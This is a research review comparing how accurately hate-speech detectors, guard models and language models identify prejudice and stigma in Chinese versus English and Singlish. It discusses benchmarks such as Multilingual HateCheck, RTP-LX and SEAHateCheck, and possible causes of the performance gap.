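*Multilingual HateCheck* consists of short test sentences in ten languages, including 3,378 in Mandarin. Native speakers adapted them from an English test suite. Each test covers one skill, such as recognising a threat or not flagging a sentence that quotes hate speech to condemn it. The team fine-tuned a multilingual encoder, XLM-T, on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts, so the model had no labelled Mandarin examples. The table shows how often the model was right.

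| Kind of test | Mandarin | Range in the other nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| Openly dehumanising a group | 98% | 83–95% |
| Direct threat | 98% | 76–94% |
| Slur | 71% | 43–77% |
| Implicit derogation | 52% | 56–85% |
| Respelled hate speech | 77–89% | 58–95% |
| Neutral statement that names a group | 80% | 44–89% |
| Quoting hate speech to condemn it | 44% | 10–61% |

Mandarin had the highest macro F1 of the ten languages, at 0.715, ahead of the three languages in the training data. The team suggests this may be partly because the encoder was pretrained on more Mandarin than Arabic or Hindi. The suite can't measure a gap between Chinese and English because it contains no English and its sentences are not literal translations of each other. The results do show that a multilingual model can detect explicit hate speech in Mandarin about as well as in European languages.

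*SEAHateCheck* comes closer to a comparison with English. It reports scores for 12 language models on tests written for Singapore, in Mandarin and in Singlish, a local variety of English that borrows from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. The average F1 was 0.70 in Mandarin and 0.74 in Singlish, and nine of the 12 models did better in Singlish. OpenAI's o3 was the best in both, at 0.83. The model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 0.67 in Mandarin and 0.77 in Singlish, so a Chinese developer's model does not necessarily do better in Chinese. Models may do worse in Singlish than in standard English, in which case the gap between Mandarin and standard English would be larger.

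Fine-tuning widened this gap. The team fine-tuned nine of the models on social media posts, including 5,000 from COLD for Mandarin and 10,000 from two English datasets for Singlish. Their average F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.77 in Singlish but fell from 0.69 to 0.63 in Mandarin. The team suspects that the training posts contained too few respelled insults, which the Mandarin tests include. But the Singlish tests include them too, so this can't be the whole explanation. COLD deals mainly with race, region and gender, whereas the Singapore tests also cover religion, disability and age. Training on COLD may have made the models more likely to miss attacks on groups it rarely mentions.

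### Guard models on RTP-LX

For *RTP-LX* (2024), de Wynter, Watts and colleagues had professional translators adapt 1,000 toxic prompts from the American forum Reddit into 27 other languages. The translators could replace American references with local ones. For each of these languages, the team also collected 50 to 100 prompts that might offend native speakers but contained no profanity and were hard to translate.

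De Wynter and colleagues tested ten language models and compared their ratings with those of human annotators. Across all languages, the models recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well, but did poorly on microaggressions, bias and attacks on identity. Their agreement with the annotators was up to about ten points lower in languages with little online text than in those with a lot. This trend is weak evidence about Chinese, however, because the paper puts Chinese in class 1 on a scale from 0 to 5, far below English in class 5, although there is plenty of Chinese text online.

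*OpenGuardrails* (2025), a report from the developers of a competing guard, gives separate F1 scores on RTP-LX for English and Chinese.

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 2.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.38 | 0.35 | 2.5 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5.0 |
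| WildGuard 7B | 0.94 | 0.81 | 13.3 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.95 | 0.77 | 18.0 |

All the guards did worse in Chinese, but the smaller differences may come from the test. If the Chinese set included the extra local prompts, it was harder than the English one. A guard that finds 90 percent of 1,000 toxic prompts and raises no false alarms has an F1 of 0.95. Adding 50 prompts that it misses would lower its F1 to 0.92, and adding 100 would lower it to 0.90. That could explain a difference of two to five points, but not one of 13 or 18.

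RTP-LX covers all kinds of toxic language, and most of its prompts are toxic. The scores therefore mainly measure how many toxic prompts a guard flags. They are weak evidence of how often it raises false alarms or how well it detects prejudice in particular.

### The same text in Singlish and Chinese

A benchmark from Singapore separates prejudice from other harms. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, collected 1,341 texts in Singlish and translated them into Chinese with GPT-4o mini. Human raters gave a sample of these translations 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for translations that experts had chosen or written. Three language models labelled the Singlish texts by majority vote, and the translations kept those labels.

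The team ran 13 moderation systems on the texts, and the table gives F1 for seven of them. "Discriminatory remarks" are negative stereotypes and insults about a protected group, such as "Malays are always late".

| System | All harms, Singlish | All harms, Chinese | Discriminatory remarks, Singlish | Discriminatory remarks, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
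| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.79 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Perspective API | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Eleven systems have scores for discriminatory remarks in both languages. Eight did worse in Chinese, two of them by less than half a point, but the other three did so much better in Chinese that the average was 0.44 in both languages. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, which is not among the eleven, scored 0.71 on these remarks in Singlish but flagged almost nothing in Chinese, with an F1 of 0.006 for all harms. Builders should first check that a commercial service works in Chinese at all.

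The equal averages do not mean that detection works as well in Chinese as in standard English. Translation probably replaced some Singlish slang with more familiar Chinese wording, which would make the Chinese versions easier to judge. The team had also generated 293 of the texts by looking for Singlish sentences that five existing systems misjudged. Llama Guard 3 was one of the five, so its Singlish score is probably too low and its disadvantage in Chinese larger than measured.

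Scores for discriminatory remarks also depend on how well a system's categories match the benchmark's. Qwen3Guard has no separate category for prejudice, which helps explain its low scores.

### Mental-health stigma in English and Chinese

Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, compared standard English with Chinese by asking GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B to decide whether interviews were stigmatising. In the interviews, people told a chatbot how they felt about Avery, a fictional person with a mental illness. One participant said they would try to help Avery but would be "on guard" because of a "possible violent outburst".

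The interviews were in English. Xu and Hu translated them with DeepL, had GPT-4.1 check that the meaning was the same, and inspected a sample by hand. Each model judged every conversation 30 times in each language, and Xu and Hu used the majority verdict. The instructions were in the same language as the conversation.

| Model | Recall, English | Recall, Chinese | Precision, English | Precision, Chinese |
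|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.466 | 0.428 | 0.943 | 0.927 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.547 | 0.441 | 0.930 | 0.927 |

GPT-4o and Qwen both detected fewer stigmatising conversations in Chinese than in English, while their precision barely changed. Judging from the published statistics, about 390 conversations were stigmatising. GPT-4o detected 31 of them only in English and 16 only in Chinese, a net loss of 15, which is just large enough to be statistically significant (p = 0.04). Qwen detected 54 only in English and 13 only in Chinese, a net loss of 41, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

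The recall gap was nearly the same when Xu and Hu used Google's translation instead of DeepL's. It also persisted when they removed the sentence from the prompt telling the model that it was a competent annotator, but its size depended on the prompt. GPT-4o's gap grew from 4 to 14 points without that sentence. Precision in that test was also 8 to 10 points lower in Chinese.

The tests changed the language of the instructions and the language of the conversation together, so they cannot show the effect of each one. In Yang and colleagues' tests of respelled insults, Chinese instructions greatly raised GPT-4o's recall, so they do not always lower it. Running all four combinations of instruction and conversation language would separate the two effects.

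Translation is another weakness. The labels describe the English originals, and both translation programs may have softened the same remarks. A Chinese reader might find some of the translations less stigmatising. If so, the models' Chinese classifications would be partly right.

Xu and Hu also gave the models questionnaires about mental illness, to see whether a change in attitude might explain the result. GPT-4o scored higher for stigma in Chinese on every scale, and Qwen on all but one. The largest difference was in GPT-4o's answers about whether seeking help is shameful. Those answers averaged 2.86 out of 5 in Chinese and 2.33 in English, a difference of 1.09 standard deviations. Qwen's difference on the same scale was 0.27. Xu and Hu suggest that text in each language reflects its speakers' attitudes, and that Chinese prompts bring out more stigmatising attitudes.

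The evidence that models fail to detect a stigma because their own answers reflect it is weak, though the link is plausible. GPT-4o's answers shifted more than Qwen's on five of the seven measures, yet Qwen lost far more recall. Xu and Hu also asked each question 100 times with the randomness set to zero and treated the answers as independent observations, so their significance tests for the questionnaires overstate the strength of the evidence. The help-seeking scale has only ten questions, and repeating them adds little information.

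The lower recall could also reflect a general tendency to choose less serious labels in Chinese. When the same models rated the severity of depression in social media posts, a task that does not involve prejudice, GPT-4o underestimated it in 21.7 percent of cases in Chinese and 18.5 percent in English. Qwen underestimated it in 15.4 percent of cases in Chinese and 12.4 percent in English.

### Possible causes of the gap

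The explanation researchers have come closest to testing is that detectors do worse in Chinese because their safety training was mostly in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a multilingual guard, argues that a guard may understand another language well and still misjudge text in it, because its training never required it to separate safe from unsafe text in that language.

WildGuard's results fit this argument. Its developers trained it on an English-only collection. On RTP-LX, its F1 was 13 points lower in Chinese than in English, and on Chua and colleagues' texts it was 10 points lower in Chinese than in Singlish. PolyGuard's developers translated text from the same collection into 16 other languages, including Chinese, and PolyGuard-Qwen's F1 on RTP-LX was only two points lower in Chinese than in English. The guards started from different base models, so this is not a controlled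 test. PolyGuard-Qwen builds on Alibaba's Qwen, which may already have been better at Chinese.

Safety training in English can carry over to other languages, at least for what a model writes. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained to refuse harmful requests only in English produced harmful output for 1.6 percent of RTP-LX prompts in widely used languages, compared with 2.3 percent for a version trained on a balanced mix of languages. But refusing to write abuse is a different task from detecting it. In a systematic review, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) warn that safety mechanisms built for English, including those for toxicity detection, may not carry over to other languages.

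A shortage of labelled Chinese data probably doesn't fully explain the difference between Chinese and English results. The encoder in *Multilingual HateCheck* did best on Mandarin without any labelled Mandarin posts, and the models in *SEAHateCheck* got worse at Mandarin after training on 5,000 of them. Translating English data did not improve COLDetector's accuracy either. The content of the labelled posts seems to matter at least as much as their number. None of these studies trained the same model on equal amounts of comparable Chinese and English data, so the effect of quantity alone is unknown.

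Different definitions of prejudice affect comparisons between datasets and can also bias matched tests. *Multilingual HateCheck* uses a definition based on Western law. Its Mandarin sentences are about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants, but they don't cover prejudice against people from particular Chinese provinces, a major topic in COLD. A multilingual model could do well on these tests and still miss the regional insults that are common on Chinese forums.

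Nobody has properly tested whether the gap between Chinese and English detection comes from missing cultural knowledge. The local prompts in RTP-LX are well suited to this, since their writers chose things that were hard to translate. De Wynter and colleagues report only how a word list did on them. It flagged 24 percent of toxic prompts on average, and its rate was about eight percentage points lower on the local prompts than on those adapted from English. A useful next step would be to compare a model's scores on the two sets of prompts in Chinese.

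The Chinese script probably explains little of the gap on ordinary text. In *Multilingual HateCheck*, the encoder recognised 89 percent of hateful sentences written with sound-alike characters, 88 percent of those with characters split into their parts, and 77 percent of those in pinyin. These figures are within the range for respelled sentences in the other languages. The loss of recall in Xu and Hu's study also occurred with standard spelling.

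### Whether implicit prejudice widens the gap

*Multilingual HateCheck* provides the strongest sign that implicit prejudice is especially hard to detect in Chinese. The encoder classified 52 percent of the implicit Mandarin sentences correctly, the lowest figure of the ten languages, but averaged 87 percent on the three Mandarin tests of explicit derogation. This 35-point gap is the largest in the suite, followed by 23 points in German.

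That result comes from one 2022 encoder tested on a small number of sentences. The Mandarin percentages are consistent with 140 implicit test cases, probably 20 sentences each repeated with seven group names, so a few difficult sentences could have a large effect on the result. There is no English score for comparison.

Chua and colleagues' results include separate scores for six systems on discriminatory remarks and on calls to harm a group. In five of the six, Chinese compared less well with Singlish on discriminatory remarks, which are usually less direct, than on calls for harm. But on average, Chinese scored about four points lower than Singlish on both kinds, because Microsoft's Azure service did far worse on calls for harm in Chinese. Many of the discriminatory remarks are also openly insulting, so they are a poor test of whether a system can detect implicit prejudice.

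Xu and Hu's interviews probably contain much implied stigma, like the remark about a violent outburst. But Xu and Hu did not separate open from implied stigma, so their results can't show which kind the models missed more often in Chinese.

The gap may therefore be larger for implicit prejudice, but the evidence is weak, especially for current models. GPT-5.5 did very well on the Chinese comments in VARM-Bench, but Yuan and colleagues did not run a matching English test. To measure the gap, researchers would need explicit and implicit posts written by native speakers of each language, with bilingual annotators labelling all of them under the same rules.
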